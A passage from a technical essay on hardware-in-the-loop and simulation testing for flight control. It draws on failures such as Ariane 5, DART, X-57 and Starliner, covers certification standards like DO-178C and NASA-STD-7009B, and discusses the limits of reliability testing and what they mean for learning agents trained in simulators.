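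An open-loop test would miss the oscillation. If the nose settles after three swings in the recording, it does so in the test too, even though every rudder command comes 150 milliseconds late. An engineer who checked the timing would notice the delay, but not that it makes the aircraft oscillate. With the plant model connected, the oscillation appears within seconds.

In *A Practical Framework for Incremental Testing and Technology Maturation of Spacecraft Autonomy*, Hobbs, Bissonnette and colleagues (2026) criticise traditional spacecraft testing for often relying on recorded data. They tested a neural network trained by reinforcement learning to choose where a small satellite should point. When they connected the flight processor to a simulated satellite, they found the network was sending commands too often for the satellite to settle between manoeuvres. Recorded data would not have revealed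 this problem, because the recorded motion would have been the same however often the commands came.

### Faults that reached the aircraft

Engineers also use rigs to cause faults deliberately, which is called failure injection. The AFTI/F-16, an experimental US fighter of the 1980s, had three digital flight control computers and an analogue backup. Mackall (1988), in *Development and Flight Test Experiences With a Flight-Crucial Digital Control System*, lists 34 components and signals that engineers considered for failure tests on the ground. The faults included cutting a computer's power and halting its processor. Another fault sent the commands from all three computers to their limits, to imitate a software error common to all three.

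The aircraft still produced 15 listed failure indications in flight, some of them repeatedly. Mackall attributed nine to system integration, or how the parts worked together, and only one to a hardware fault, a connector with loose contacts. On flight 44, two of the three computer channels failed, and the aircraft landed using the remaining one.

For six of the nine, including flight 44, the correction was to make the computers vote on their software switches. Without a vote, two healthy computers that read slightly different sensor values can set such a switch differently. They then calculate different commands, and the monitoring software registers a failure. Nothing has broken, so a list of broken parts is little help in finding such faults.

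An iron bird is meant to catch more of these problems before flight. HBM, which supplies measuring equipment for these rigs, describes a full-scale frame that holds the aircraft's systems as far apart as they are in the real aircraft, with a system that imitates aerodynamic loads. Engineers once used iron birds mainly for flight controls, but Aerospace Testing International reports that the rigs are now central to developing all of an aircraft's systems together.

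NASA's electric X-57 had no iron bird. McLaughlin, Vidyasagar and colleagues explain in *X-57 Flight Systems Integration Path* that the project had expected to use mostly off-the-shelf parts and integrate them quickly. Its engineers tested the motor-controller software in a laboratory with one controller and a motor without a propeller. Before they connected the motor, they found that a controller began a restart as soon as an overvoltage cleared, when it should have waited.

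Other faults appeared only on the aircraft. The software read the motor-arming switch backwards. The controllers also shut down as the motors sped up to 1,700 revolutions per minute, above the laboratory's limit of 1,500. Each motor on the aircraft had two controllers, and a disarmed controller's speed estimate stayed at zero because of an error in a documented equation. The laboratory used a single controller, so it could not test that estimate.

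Shielding the motor cables reduced electrical interference on the bench but increased it on the X-57 aircraft, where the shielding created a short path to the airframe. The engineers later built what they called a hardware-in-the-loop rig, with a real battery and motor but no simulated aircraft, and used it to trace a loss of battery data to interference. The project ended before the X-57 flew.

McLaughlin and colleagues believe that an iron bird would have saved time and money. They are judging in hindsight, but several of the faults needed only full power or a second controller to appear, and a good iron bird would have had both. It might still have missed the shielding problem, which depended on the aircraft's own structure.

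### How well the rig predicted a flight

Hobbs and colleagues could compare their tests with an actual flight. The satellite had to point a sensor in a set direction while keeping it at least 45 degrees away from the Sun. The network's developers trained it on a textbook-level model, then tested it in a more detailed simulation and with the flight processor. For the HIL tests, they added a twin of the satellite's attitude control board, which drives the wheels that turn the satellite. In orbit, the satellite turned away from its target when the Sun came too close, as it had in the ground tests.

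The simulated and real motions matched closely, with an attitude error typically below 5 degrees. The largest differences came while the satellite settled after big turns. However, the team made the comparison after the flight, using the satellite's actual starting conditions. That is a fair test of the models, but it is easier than forecasting the flight. The team considers an exact forecast nearly impossible because nobody knows the starting state precisely enough beforehand.

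The textbook model also matched the flight closely, so the hardware added little to the prediction in this case. The hardware was more useful for finding defects, since the processor tests also exposed an error in how the software calculated pointing commands. A satellite turning in orbit is much easier to model than an aircraft near the stall, so an aircraft rig would not necessarily predict flight as well. The team had not yet injected faults into its HIL tests or measured the force from the wheels.

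### Mistakes that the rig shares with the design

An emulator contains its author's assumptions about the equipment it replaces. If the yaw damper's designer and the gyroscope emulator's author both assume a perfect gyroscope, the software can pass every test and still fail with a real one.

DART, a NASA spacecraft launched in April 2005, was designed to approach a satellite without human help. According to NASA's *Overview of the DART Mishap Investigation Results*, the spacecraft's main GPS receiver measured velocity with an error of about 0.6 metres per second, whereas the simulated receiver in preflight tests measured it perfectly.

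DART's software kept its own estimate of position and speed and compared it with the measurements. When the two differed too much, the software discarded the estimate and started again from the GPS reading. A velocity error then pulled the new estimate away from the measurements, which caused another reset about three minutes later. This cycle continued throughout the mission, and the thrusters wasted fuel correcting for errors in the estimate.

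DART eventually hit the satellite at 1.5 metres per second. At that moment, its navigation system calculated that DART was 130 metres from the satellite and moving away. The collision avoidance software used the same faulty data.

The emulator was one of several causes. The team knew of the receiver's fault but had never installed the software correction. It had also changed a setting late in development without testing it properly, and the change made the software give too much weight to its own estimate. Investigators found that the original setting would have stopped the cycle of resets.

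The testers could have exposed the weakness without knowing the receiver's actual error. Under the requirements, the software had to tolerate velocity errors of up to 2 metres per second, so it would have been reasonable to test it with an emulator that produced errors of that size. Investigators of Ariane 5 and Starliner also found fault with what engineers had simulated or left out.

The plant model can hide a mistake in the same way. If it makes the rudder 20 per cent too strong, that error is present at every stage from the first equations to the iron bird. Flight data can reduce such errors. *Modeling and Hardware-in-the-Loop Simulation for a Small Unmanned Aerial Vehicle*, by Jung and Tsiotras, first calculates a small drone's aerodynamic figures from its shape, then uses flight tests to obtain values for its stability and response to the controls. A new aircraft has no flight data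 before its first flight, which is one reason regulators do not accept rig tests as proof of everything.

### Too slow for a million trials

Software-in-the-loop tests can run much faster than real time, but a HIL rig has to run in real time because it includes real equipment. A hydraulic actuator takes as long to move on a rig as it does in an aircraft. A learning agent that needed a million one-minute episodes would occupy a rig continuously for 694 days, while a simulator running 1,000 times faster than real time would finish in about 17 hours.

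Learning agents do most of their training in software, and engineers use the rig to test the finished policy. Hobbs and colleagues ran thousands of tests on the textbook model, but only ten with the flight processor and eight with the control board. Even if all eight control-board tests had been flawless and had fairly represented conditions in orbit, the true failure rate could still have been as high as 31 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. At 20 minutes each, those runs would occupy one rig for about six weeks.

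So the agent learns in a simulator that may lack the delays and sticking actuators that rigs are good at revealing. Engineers can measure these on the rig, add them to the fast simulator and retrain the agent. But retraining may change the policy in situations unrelated to the correction, so engineers have to repeat all the rig tests on the new policy.

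## What the Ariane 5 and Starliner investigations found about testing

The simulated GPS receiver in DART's tests was more accurate than the real one. Engineers on the European rocket Ariane 5 also replaced a sensor with software in their main tests, and the rocket broke up on its first flight. Boeing tested the 2019 mission of its Starliner capsule in separate pieces and missed an error that crossed from one piece to the next. In 2024, Starliner thrusters that had passed their ground tests overheated in space and lost thrust.

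### How one number destroyed Ariane 5

Ariane 5 took off from Kourou in French Guiana on 4 June 1996 and broke up within 40 seconds of the command to start its main engine. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in two inertial reference units, which use gyroscopes and accelerometers to work out a rocket's attitude and motion. One unit supplied the steering data while the other ran as a spare. Both had the same hardware and software, almost unchanged from Ariane 4.

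The software included a routine that aligned the unit before launch by finding north and the direction of gravity. The routine ran for 50 seconds after the unit switched to flight mode and continued until about 40 seconds after lift-off. On earlier Ariane rockets, running it this long let controllers halt the countdown in its last seconds and restart it without a new alignment, which took 45 minutes or more. They used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need it, but its engineers kept it, presumably because they did not want to change software that worked.

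Once the rocket was moving, the alignment results meant nothing. One of them was the horizontal bias, BH, which depended on the horizontal velocity that the unit sensed. The software calculated BH as a 64-bit floating-point number, a format that can hold very large values. It then converted BH to a 16-bit signed integer, which can hold only whole numbers in the range

−32,768 ≤ BH ≤ 32,767.

Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that BH rises in proportion to time and reaches 10,000 on Ariane 4 after 40 seconds. On Ariane 5 it would reach 50,000 in the same time if there were no limit, and would pass the limit after about 26 seconds. The real conversion failed about 30 seconds after lift-off, some ten seconds before the routine would have stopped by itself.

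The programmers had known that such conversions could fail. They identified seven variables at risk but protected only four, to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent. They reasoned that the other three, including BH, either had physical limits or were far below the maximum. This was true of BH on Ariane 4, but the Board found no evidence that anyone had checked it against a trajectory.

An unprotected conversion would have done little harm if the unit had kept working, but the unit's specification required it to shut down its processor after any software error. This requirement was meant for random hardware faults, when the spare would probably be healthy. This time the spare had the same error and had shut down about 0.05 seconds before the active unit.

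The active unit then sent diagnostic data to the main computer, which treated them as flight data. The computer calculated that the rocket was pointing the wrong way and swung the nozzles of the boosters and the main engine as far as they would go. This turned the rocket more than 20 degrees to the airflow, and the boosters tore away from the main stage. Their separation triggered the self-destruct system, as designed.

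### Why the closed-loop tests missed it

Ariane 5's engineers tested the real inertial unit, and they also simulated the new trajectory many times. They never combined the two.

In the equipment tests, the unit withstood conditions harsher than expected on Ariane 5. But nobody tested it in a simulation of the countdown and the first part of the flight. The project's partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the unit's specification, so the supplier had no requirement to test against.

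The closed-loop tests took place later, at a facility where much of the rocket's real equipment ran against a simulated launcher. Engineers simulated normal flights, unusual atmospheric conditions and equipment failures. Software modules written for these tests replaced both inertial units. Some open-loop tests included the real unit, but apparently only to check its electrical connections and the format of its messages.

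A test bench cannot accelerate a sensor as a rocket does, so connecting the real unit would have required some artificial signals. Engineers could turn the unit on a moving table and feed simulated accelerometer readings into its electronics. A cheaper method was to simulate the gyroscope readings as well. Either way, the unit would have run all its own software. The project first chose the cheaper method but dropped it in 1992, for four reasons:

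- The unit was supposed to have proved itself in its own equipment tests.
- The facility's electronics could not produce signals precise enough to test the navigation software.
- Engineers could imitate failures of the unit only with a model of it.
- The unit worked in steps of 1 millisecond and the facility in steps of 6, which made the connection more complicated and could reduce precision further.

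The Board accepted these points as technically valid but disagreed with the decision. Engineers could have demonstrated the precision of the guidance system by analysis and computer simulation. The closed-loop tests were meant to show whether all the equipment worked together on this flight, and less precise signals would have been good enough for that. In the invented example, a 5 per cent error in BH would change the time of the shutdown by little more than a second, so the test would still have revealed the shutdown.

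The Board said that a test with a turntable and simulated accelerations from the predicted flight would have exposed the fault. It said only that including the unit in the closed-loop tests could have revealed the failure. After the accident, engineers ran the unit's software on a computer with the trajectory data from the flight, and it failed in the same way. This is strong evidence that what the earlier tests lacked was the unit's own software, which engineers could have tested without gyroscopes.

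In recommendation R2, the Board asked for a test facility with as much real equipment as technically feasible, where engineers would feed in realistic data and run complete closed-loop tests before every mission. In R10, it added trajectory data to the specifications and test requirements. The two recommendations depend on each other, because even the real inertial unit would have passed a test that used an Ariane 4 trajectory.

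### Whether the software was at fault

The Board blamed specification and design errors in the inertial unit's software. Gérard Le Lann, a computer scientist at France's INRIA research institute, disagreed in *An Analysis of the Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1997). He argued that the real faults were in system engineering, the work of deciding what a whole system must do and how its parts fit together. In his view, the engineers had failed to capture what the rocket and its environment required, and had then designed the onboard computing system incorrectly and given parts of it too little capacity. On this account, the 16-bit space for BH was too small for Ariane 5, though it would have been the right size for a different rocket.

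Much of the Board's own evidence supports Le Lann. The supplier followed its specification when it made the processor shut down, and the partners jointly left the trajectory out of that specification. The code still had a weakness, because the programmers could have protected BH, as they had four other variables, without knowing how fast the rocket would fly.

The disagreement affects what engineers check next time. Engineers who blame the code will look for other unprotected conversions, while those who blame system engineering will ask what each part assumes about the flight, which would also have exposed the gap in the tests. Testers usually work from the same requirements as programmers, so a condition missing from the requirements tends to be missing from both the code and the tests. Le Lann wanted engineers to prove mathematically that a design meets its requirements. Such a proof would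 help with conversions like this one only if somebody first wrote down the correct range of speeds.

### Starliner's clock

Boeing built Starliner to take astronauts to the International Space Station, and first launched it, without a crew, on 20 December 2019. Its Atlas V rocket leaves the capsule slightly short of a stable orbit, so Starliner has to fire its own engines about half an hour after lift-off. The capsule's software set its mission clock from the rocket's, but read the time too early, before the rocket's final countdown had begun, so the clock was wrong by 11 hours.

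Starliner therefore did not start the engine burn on time. Its small thrusters fired repeatedly to hold a precise attitude it did not need at that point. Controllers eventually got the capsule into orbit, but, as Aerospace America notes, it had used too much fuel to reach the station. It landed two days after launch.

The clock error led engineers to look for other mistakes in the software while the capsule was still in orbit. They found one in the instructions for discarding the service module, the section behind the crew's cabin that carries most of the thrusters. The two parts separate before re-entry, and the service module then fires thrusters to move away. The software mapped these thrusters incorrectly, so the service module could have bumped into the cabin. Controllers sent up a correction a few hours before landing.

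Nobody was aboard, but either error could have destroyed the capsule if controllers had not stepped in. NASA designated the problems a high-visibility close call, its term for a serious near miss, and planned to interview Boeing employees to assess the company's safety culture.

### A 25-hour mission in pieces

Boeing had tested the software for most parts of the mission, but not in one continuous run. A test with the rocket's systems ended when the capsule separated, and a separate test covered the next part of the mission. The clock was already wrong by separation, but nothing depended on it until the engine burn.

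Let f₁ stand for everything that happens up to separation, and f₂ for everything afterwards. If the mission starts in state s₀, its real outcome is

f₂(f₁(s₀)).

Testing the parts separately gives f₁(s₀) and f₂(ŝ₁), where ŝ₁ is the state the engineers choose to start the second test. The second result is valid for the mission only if ŝ₁ matches the state at the end of the first part in every respect that affects what follows. A test of the engine burn that starts with the right time on the clock will pass, even if the first part always leaves the clock wrong.

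John Mulholland, who managed the programme at Boeing, explained that a single run from launch to docking would have taken more than 25 hours, so the team had thought it more sensible to divide the mission. He denied that Boeing had taken shortcuts and said the team had done a great deal of testing. But he conceded that the test with the rocket would have revealed the clock error if the team had continued it through the engine burn.

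Boeing's original choice to run short tests had some merit. In a week, a rig running in real time could fit in six complete runs or 168 one-hour tests. Short tests let engineers try many more failures and repeat them after each software change. But the burn was due only half an hour after lift-off, so the length of the flight to docking does not explain why the test with the rocket ended where it did. The team could also have saved the complete state, including the clock, at the end of one test and loaded it at the start of the next, which would have carried the wrong clock time forward.

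In March 2020, a joint review by NASA and Boeing listed 61 corrective actions. The final list, in July, had 80 recommendations, 21 of them on testing and simulation. The review called for more tests of hardware and software together, a full run before each flight with as much flight hardware as possible, and action by Boeing on gaps in its simulators and emulators. The Ariane Board had made much the same recommendation, R2, 24 years earlier.

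In 2021, Boeing held a five-day rehearsal at its Houston software laboratory, using flight hardware and the final flight software. The rehearsal began more than a day before the simulated launch and continued through docking, a stay at the station, undocking and landing. A single run now included both the hand-over from the rocket and the engine burn.

The rehearsal could find faults in the software and the equipment connected to it, but a simulated thruster fails only in ways that somebody has modeled. Later that year, stuck valves in the service module stopped Boeing from launching the second flight. The capsule flew in May 2022 and reached the station, but three of the service module's thrusters failed.

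### Thrusters that worked until they got hot

Starliner carried its first crew, Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams, in June 2024. As it approached the station, its software shut down five malfunctioning thrusters. The capsule could no longer move forward, and its control of pitch and yaw was weaker. Controllers and crew recovered four of the five thrusters, and Starliner docked. After three months of tests and arguments, NASA brought the capsule back without its crew. Wilmore and Williams returned on a SpaceX capsule in March 2025.

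NASA released its investigators' report in February 2026. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* (2026) lists the causes they considered most probable. Some of the oxidiser, the liquid that lets the fuel burn in space, had turned to vapour before it reached the combustion chamber. A Teflon part in the oxidiser valves had also bulged into the flow. Both effects reduced the oxidiser supply and therefore the thrust. The investigators also cited the demands of the flight software, which controlled when the thrusters fired, but they did not blame the crew's manual flying.

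A thruster warms up when it fires and cools between firings. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each pulse heats a valve by 3 degrees and that the valve loses 10 per cent of its extra heat before the next pulse. After many pulses, its temperature just after a firing levels off at

3 / 0.10 = 30 degrees

above where it started. If hot equipment nearby halves the cooling to 5 per cent, the figure doubles to 60 degrees. After only five pulses, however, the valve would be about 12 degrees warmer in the first case and 14 in the second. A short test could easily miss the difference, and so could a long one with too much cooling.

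Something like this may have happened in the tests that cleared the thrusters for flight. According to New Space Economy's unsigned summary of the NASA report, engineers actively cooled the thrusters between runs to save time, and the tests left out heat from the larger engines next to them. These details need better confirmation, but SpaceQ lists tests that better represent mission conditions among the report's lessons, which fits this explanation.

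Boeing tried to recreate the flight on the ground while the astronauts were still at the station. Boeing's *Starliner thruster ground testing complete, data reviews underway* (2024) describes putting a new thruster through more than 1,000 pulses to imitate the flight from launch to docking, including the manual flying. The engineers then ran five versions of the return journey. They added longer and more frequent pulses to try to get closer to the heat of the real flight. This suggests that repeating the firing commands was not enough, probably because the thruster on the ground lacked the same hot surroundings.

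The Space Review's *We failed them* quotes the investigators' finding that tests before the 2019 flight had already shown that heating "could exceed qualification limits", the conditions in which the thrusters were known to work. Thrusters also failed on both flights before the crewed flight, but NASA accepted the risk "without resolving the core thermal qualification issues".

Engineers misread the earlier flights, which should have shown them where the ground tests were wrong. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that investigators of those flights had often stopped before they found the real cause, and had sometimes got the immediate cause wrong. Infrequent readings may have contributed to these mistakes. New Space Economy reports that some thruster pulses lasted only 5 milliseconds, that the capsule recorded pressure at much longer intervals, and that engineers mistook failing thrusters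 for faulty sensors. If the capsule recorded pressure every 100 milliseconds, for example, it would catch only about one in 20 of the shortest pulses. SpaceQ confirms that the investigators wanted more frequent readings.

The investigators also found that NASA had known too little about the design of a spacecraft it was buying as a service, and that Boeing had not made sure the thrusters would stay within tested conditions once they were part of the whole vehicle. They found that managers had been more willing to accept risk because NASA wanted a second company to fly its crews. These findings rest partly on 66 interviews, many of them about disputes in which the people interviewed had taken sides. Outsiders cannot fully check the technical findings because NASA blacked out many details of the thruster failures.

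### What remains to be tested

In February 2026, engineers had a plausible but unsettled explanation for the thruster failures. Aerospace America reported that the root cause was still unknown, and NASA said it was still working on it. Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew programme, said engineers were using test data to build models of the thrusters. He wanted to be comfortable with the models' predictions before setting a launch date.

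One of the crew cabin's separate thrusters also failed during the descent, leaving only one to control the same movement. The investigators concluded that a crew would have died if that one had failed too. Their leading theory is that leftover propellant reacted with carbon dioxide to form an acid, which corroded the thruster. Helium had also leaked from seven of the service module's eight manifolds, probably because the oxidiser damaged the seals and some fitted badly. A test of a clean, new part may be too short to reveal the corrosion or the seal damage, because both are slow chemical effects.

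The next flight, Starliner-1, will carry cargo but no crew. NASA (2025) planned it for April 2026 at the earliest. *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (Emily B, 2026) reported in late October 2026 that the spacecraft was fully assembled and due to launch in January 2027.

According to Xinhua's *NASA, Boeing outline next steps for Starliner* (2026), Starliner-1 will test Boeing's changes to deal with the heat in the service module, and NASA also wants data from the flight for certifying the spacecraft. Boeing will change the design of the thruster valves only after this flight, and NASA does not expect to fly astronauts until 2028. Starliner-1 can therefore show whether the current valves now run cooler, but the redesigned valves will need further tests in a realistic thermal environment to show that they work.

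Xinhua also reports that the investigators made 61 recommendations to NASA. These are separate from the 61 corrective actions of March 2020, which dealt with the software errors on the first flight.

### The same gaps in a learning agent's simulator

A learning agent's simulator could have all three gaps. Ariane's gap is probably the most common, because simple simulators calculate speed and attitude from their equations and give them directly to the agent. If a policy learns to climb faster than the real sensor can handle, the simulator will still supply perfect readings. Engineers can reduce this risk by running the sensor's own software inside the simulator, much as investigators did after Flight 501. This slows each trial but does not require a rocket or a turntable.

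The gap in Starliner's 2019 tests resembles the reset between episodes in simulated training. If every episode starts with a correct clock and settled sensors, the agent gets no practice with the states that earlier phases actually leave behind. Its average score in simulation can be excellent even if it would fail after every real hand-over from one phase to the next.

Boeing's reason for dividing the mission is weaker when the simulator is fast. At 1,000 times real time, a 25-hour flight takes 90 seconds. A million such flights would still take nearly three years on one computer, so engineers may want to train mostly on short episodes. They could start some episodes from states saved at the end of earlier phases, and test the finished policy on complete missions.

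The thruster problem is harder to fix. Resetting a simulated spacecraft usually returns its temperatures to their starting values, so a policy trained in five-minute episodes may never encounter an hour's accumulated heat. Some simulators leave out temperature entirely. An agent could then learn to steer with thousands of tiny pulses that carry no penalty in training but overheat the real valves. Longer episodes help only if the simulator includes heating, and engineers can model that accurately only after measuring it on something close to the whole vehicle.

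On Ariane and on Starliner's first flight, the pieces missing from the tests already existed, and engineers could have connected them with some extra work. The thruster problem required physical knowledge that engineers did not yet have. An agent cannot gain that knowledge by training longer in the same simulator.

### How obvious the missing tests were

The test that would have prevented an accident is easy to name afterward, but before the flight it is one of hundreds that engineers could add, most of which would find nothing. The Ariane Board acknowledged that reviewers had dealt with thousands of problems and potential failures, and that errors of this kind are hard to spot. Accident reports also don't show how often similar gaps in testing are harmless.

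Some of these failures were easier to foresee than others. Ariane's engineers had recognised that the inertial units should be included in the closed-loop tests, but then changed their minds. However, the Board described no earlier warning about BH, and the same conversion had never failed on Ariane 4. Before Starliner's first flight, the engineers knew they had divided the mission for testing, but not that the clock was wrong. The case against those who approved the 2024 flight is stronger, because they had warnings about the thrusters from ground tests and from failures on two earlier flights.

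Ariane 4 also shows why a record of success can mislead. Its alignment routine was just as badly protected, but the rocket never flew fast enough in the first 40 seconds to cause a failure. The software became dangerous when it was reused on Ariane 5, which followed a different trajectory. Retraining a learning agent can by itself cause such a change, because the new policy may fly the vehicle faster or fire its thrusters more often.

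## When simulation counts as evidence for certification

An aircraft manufacturer has to convince both its own engineers and a regulator that its control software is safe. The regulator gives certification credit when it accepts a test or analysis as evidence that the design meets a particular requirement. It can give this credit for a simulation, but what the manufacturer has to prove about the simulator depends on what the simulation is meant to show.

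### From a broken fin to a software test

A faulty yaw damper that swung the rudder from stop to stop at high speed could break off the tail fin, as the first officer's pedal inputs did on Flight 587. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) describes acceptable ways to show that an aircraft's equipment meets the safety rule for such failures. The usual target is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) calculates that, at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of one such failure in 30 years. The target is less extreme than it sounds because it applies to only one of the many systems on the aircraft.

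Engineers divide the aircraft's requirement into smaller ones until they reach something they can test. With invented numbers, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Requirement | Typical evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | No fault in the yaw damper may overload the fin | Load calculations, flight tests |
| System | The yaw damper may move the rudder by at most 5 degrees | Simulated faults, rig tests |
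| Software | If the calculated command exceeds 5 degrees, send 5 degrees | Code reviews, software tests |
| Test case | For a yaw rate that calls for 8 degrees, the output is 5 degrees | A recorded result |

Engineers may simulate the aircraft to choose the 5-degree limit, and later run the software on a simulated flight computer to check that it obeys the limit. The aircraft simulation needs accurate fin loads, while the software test needs an accurate imitation of the processor.

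*ARP4754B Guidelines for Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems* (2023), from the engineering standards body SAE, covers the aircraft and system levels. Its practices include validating the requirements (checking that they are the right ones) and verifying that the design meets them. If the fin can withstand only 4 degrees of repeated rudder movement at some speed, software that passes every test of its 5-degree limit can still destroy the aircraft, because the requirement itself is wrong.

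Regulators have been slow to adopt the new edition, ARP4754B. The FAA's 2011 circular, *Development of Civil Aircraft and Systems*, remains active and recognises the previous edition, ARP4754A. According to Jama Software's *ARP4754B Explained*, a vendor's guide, no FAA revision cites the new edition, though the FAA states in lists from 2026 that the 2011 circular addresses the required aspects of ARP4754B. The guide also reports that EASA published guidance based on the new edition in December 2024.

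### Which computer the test runs on

DO-178C, from the standards organisation RTCA, covers the software levels of the chain. It sets objectives, and describes activities that can meet them and evidence that they have been met. The FAA recognises it in *AC 20-115D*, and EASA gives closely matching European guidance in *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*. RTCA's *DO-178() Software Standards Documents & Training* still lists DO-178C, which dates from December 2011, as the current version. Manufacturers may propose another method, but the FAA expects those who choose DO-178C to follow it in all applicable respects.

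The standard sorts software into five levels by the harm a failure could do, and Level A, for catastrophic failures, has the most demanding objectives. One of them is to show by testing that each condition in a decision in the code can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the yaw damper engages only if the pilot has switched it on, the aircraft is airborne and the gyroscope is working. These three conditions have eight combinations, but four tests are enough: one with all three conditions true, and three with a different condition false each time. With ten conditions, 11 tests could replace 1,024. The method is good at finding a condition that has no effect, but it cannot find one that the designers forgot to include.

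Many of these tests can count toward certification when run on an ordinary office computer, called the host, or on an emulator of the target, which is the flight computer. The manufacturer has to identify how the test computer differs from the target and consider whether those differences could hide an error. In the invented Ariane example, a host with 32-bit integers could have stored the value of 50,000 that overflowed the rocket's 16-bit integer, so the test would have passed.

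Some tests have to run on the target hardware, because only those tests can show that the finished program works with the real processor, memory, timing and connections. A program that passes its logic tests on a fast host computer may still finish its calculations too late on the target.

DO-331 adapts DO-178C for projects in which engineers build the control logic as an executable model and often generate the flight code from it. Simulating the model can count as certification evidence that the design meets its requirements, provided that those requirements come from outside the model. If an engineer entered 8 degrees instead of 5 in the model and then derived the tests from it, the tests would expect 8 degrees and pass. Even if the model is correct, engineers still have to run tests on the flight computer, because the simulation runs without that computer.

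DO-330 covers the qualification of software tools, including some simulators and test programs. A tool needs qualification when it replaces or automates a step that DO-178C requires and nobody checks its output. The strictest level applies to a tool that generates Level A code, because its errors could end up in the aircraft. A test tool can only miss an error, so its requirements are lighter. Qualification shows only that a tool meets its own specification, so a qualified simulator could still have the wrong rudder data if the error was in its specification.

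### Solving the equations and matching the aircraft

NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes verification from validation. Verification determines whether a model meets its specification, including whether the computer solves the equations accurately enough. Validation determines how well the model represents the real world for its intended use.

Suppose that a simulator calculates how a swing dies out from the equation

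dr/dt = −kr,

where r is the yaw rate and k is the damping. The engineers set k to 3 per second, so an exact solution leaves 5.0 per cent of the original yaw rate after one second. A simple program that advances in steps of 0.1 seconds multiplies r by 0.7 at each step and leaves only 2.8 per cent. With steps of 0.01 seconds it leaves 4.8 per cent, so smaller steps nearly cure this verification error. If the real aircraft has a k of 2, however, 13.5 per cent of the swing remains after one second. Smaller steps cannot correct that error, because it is in the value of k, and only data from the aircraft can reveal it.

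NASA wrote the standard after the loss of the Space Shuttle Columbia, partly in response to the accident investigators' findings. The current revision, 7009B, dates from 5 March 2024 and has 43 requirements. It is an engineering standard for NASA's own programmes and does not confer civil certification, but it is unusually explicit about how to judge a simulator. A separate NASA handbook (2026) adds guidance on applying the standard to AI models.

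Reviewers rate a model from 0 to 4 on each of five factors: the origin of its data, its verification, its validation, the technical reviews of its development, and the management of that development. They have to meet every condition for a level and get no partial credit. The levels for validation are roughly these:

| Level | What the model has to match |
|---|---|
| 0 | Too little evidence to judge |
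| 1 | The concept suits a clearly stated problem |
| 2 | Measurements from a representative system, for some important results |
| 3 | The real system in a representative environment, for all important results and much of its operating range |
| 4 | The real system in its operating environment, for all results and the whole operating range |

Agreement with a more detailed model can also qualify, if that model has itself reached the level. A simulation of a new aircraft's fin loads might reach Level 2 with data from an older aircraft, but Level 3 only after enough flights of the new one. NASA advises against combining the factors into one score, so excellent management cannot make up for missing flight data.

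The 2024 revision moved the assessment of a particular result into a separate step with six factors. These include whether the model suits the proposed use, how uncertain the result is, and whether a small change in the inputs would alter it greatly. NASA also rates how much a decision depends on the model. It rates the model's influence as negligible when there are ample flight or test data for the real system, and as controlling when the model is the only source of information.

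The standard's "domain of validation" corresponds to the validity range. NASA notes that engineers can extrapolate beyond this domain if they stay within the broader limits where the model still produces results.

### Replacing a crash test with a calculation

Regulators let analysis replace a physical test of aircraft seats under stated conditions. US rules for large aeroplanes require dynamic seat tests, including a forward impact with a peak of at least 16 times the acceleration of gravity. A manufacturer can use a rational analysis instead, but only if it is based on dynamic tests of a similar type of seat.

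The FAA's advisory circular AC 20-146A explains how a manufacturer can use a computer model to help certify an aircraft seat. After validating the model against test results, the manufacturer can use it to find the most demanding arrangement to test, or to justify a change to a seat that has already passed. If the manufacturer makes a bracket slightly thicker, for example, the old crash tests are still good evidence about most of the seat. A seat that collapses in a new way in a crash is a poor candidate for this approach, because the earlier tests didn't show whether the model can predict that kind of collapse.

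This limit on extrapolation makes the permission reasonable. The crash also lasts a fraction of a second and follows a prescribed deceleration, so the seat, unlike a closed-loop controller, cannot steer itself into conditions that the model simulates poorly.

### Why nobody tests for three billion hours

Tests could, in principle, show directly that software fails less than once in a billion hours. Suppose that it fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of T hours without a failure is then e^(−λT). To have 95 per cent confidence, the test must be so long that software failing at exactly the permitted rate would have only a 5 per cent chance of passing:

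e^(−λT) = 0.05, so T = ln 20 / λ ≈ 3.0 / 10⁻⁹ = 3 billion hours.

On one computer, that is about 340,000 years.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli make the same point with a slightly stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour mission. Ten copies of such a system would run for about 114,000 years on average before one failed. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would be about 114 years, and a test that ended at the first failure would still leave large statistical errors.

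Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what an observer should believe who knows nothing about the software beforehand. After t₀ hours without a failure, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Software that has run for 1,000 hours of testing without a failure has an estimated 99 per cent chance of surviving the next ten hours, but only an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. An even chance of surviving a billion hours requires a billion hours of testing without a failure. An observer who already had good reasons to trust the software could accept a shorter test, but most of the confidence would come from those reasons and not from the test.

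Finding and fixing bugs doesn't solve the problem. Bugs that cause frequent failures are the easiest to find, so later fixes take longer and bring smaller improvements. Littlewood and Strigini cite data on some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in roughly 5,000 years of running. Butler and Finelli extrapolated the failure trends of six experimental programs to the ultra-reliable range. They estimated that finding the last bug that had to be fixed to reach that range would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

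A correction can also introduce a new fault, so the engineers need new evidence about the corrected version, as they do for a retrained policy. For the same reason, a learning agent's millions of training flights don't count as tests of the finished policy, even if the last few thousand were perfect.

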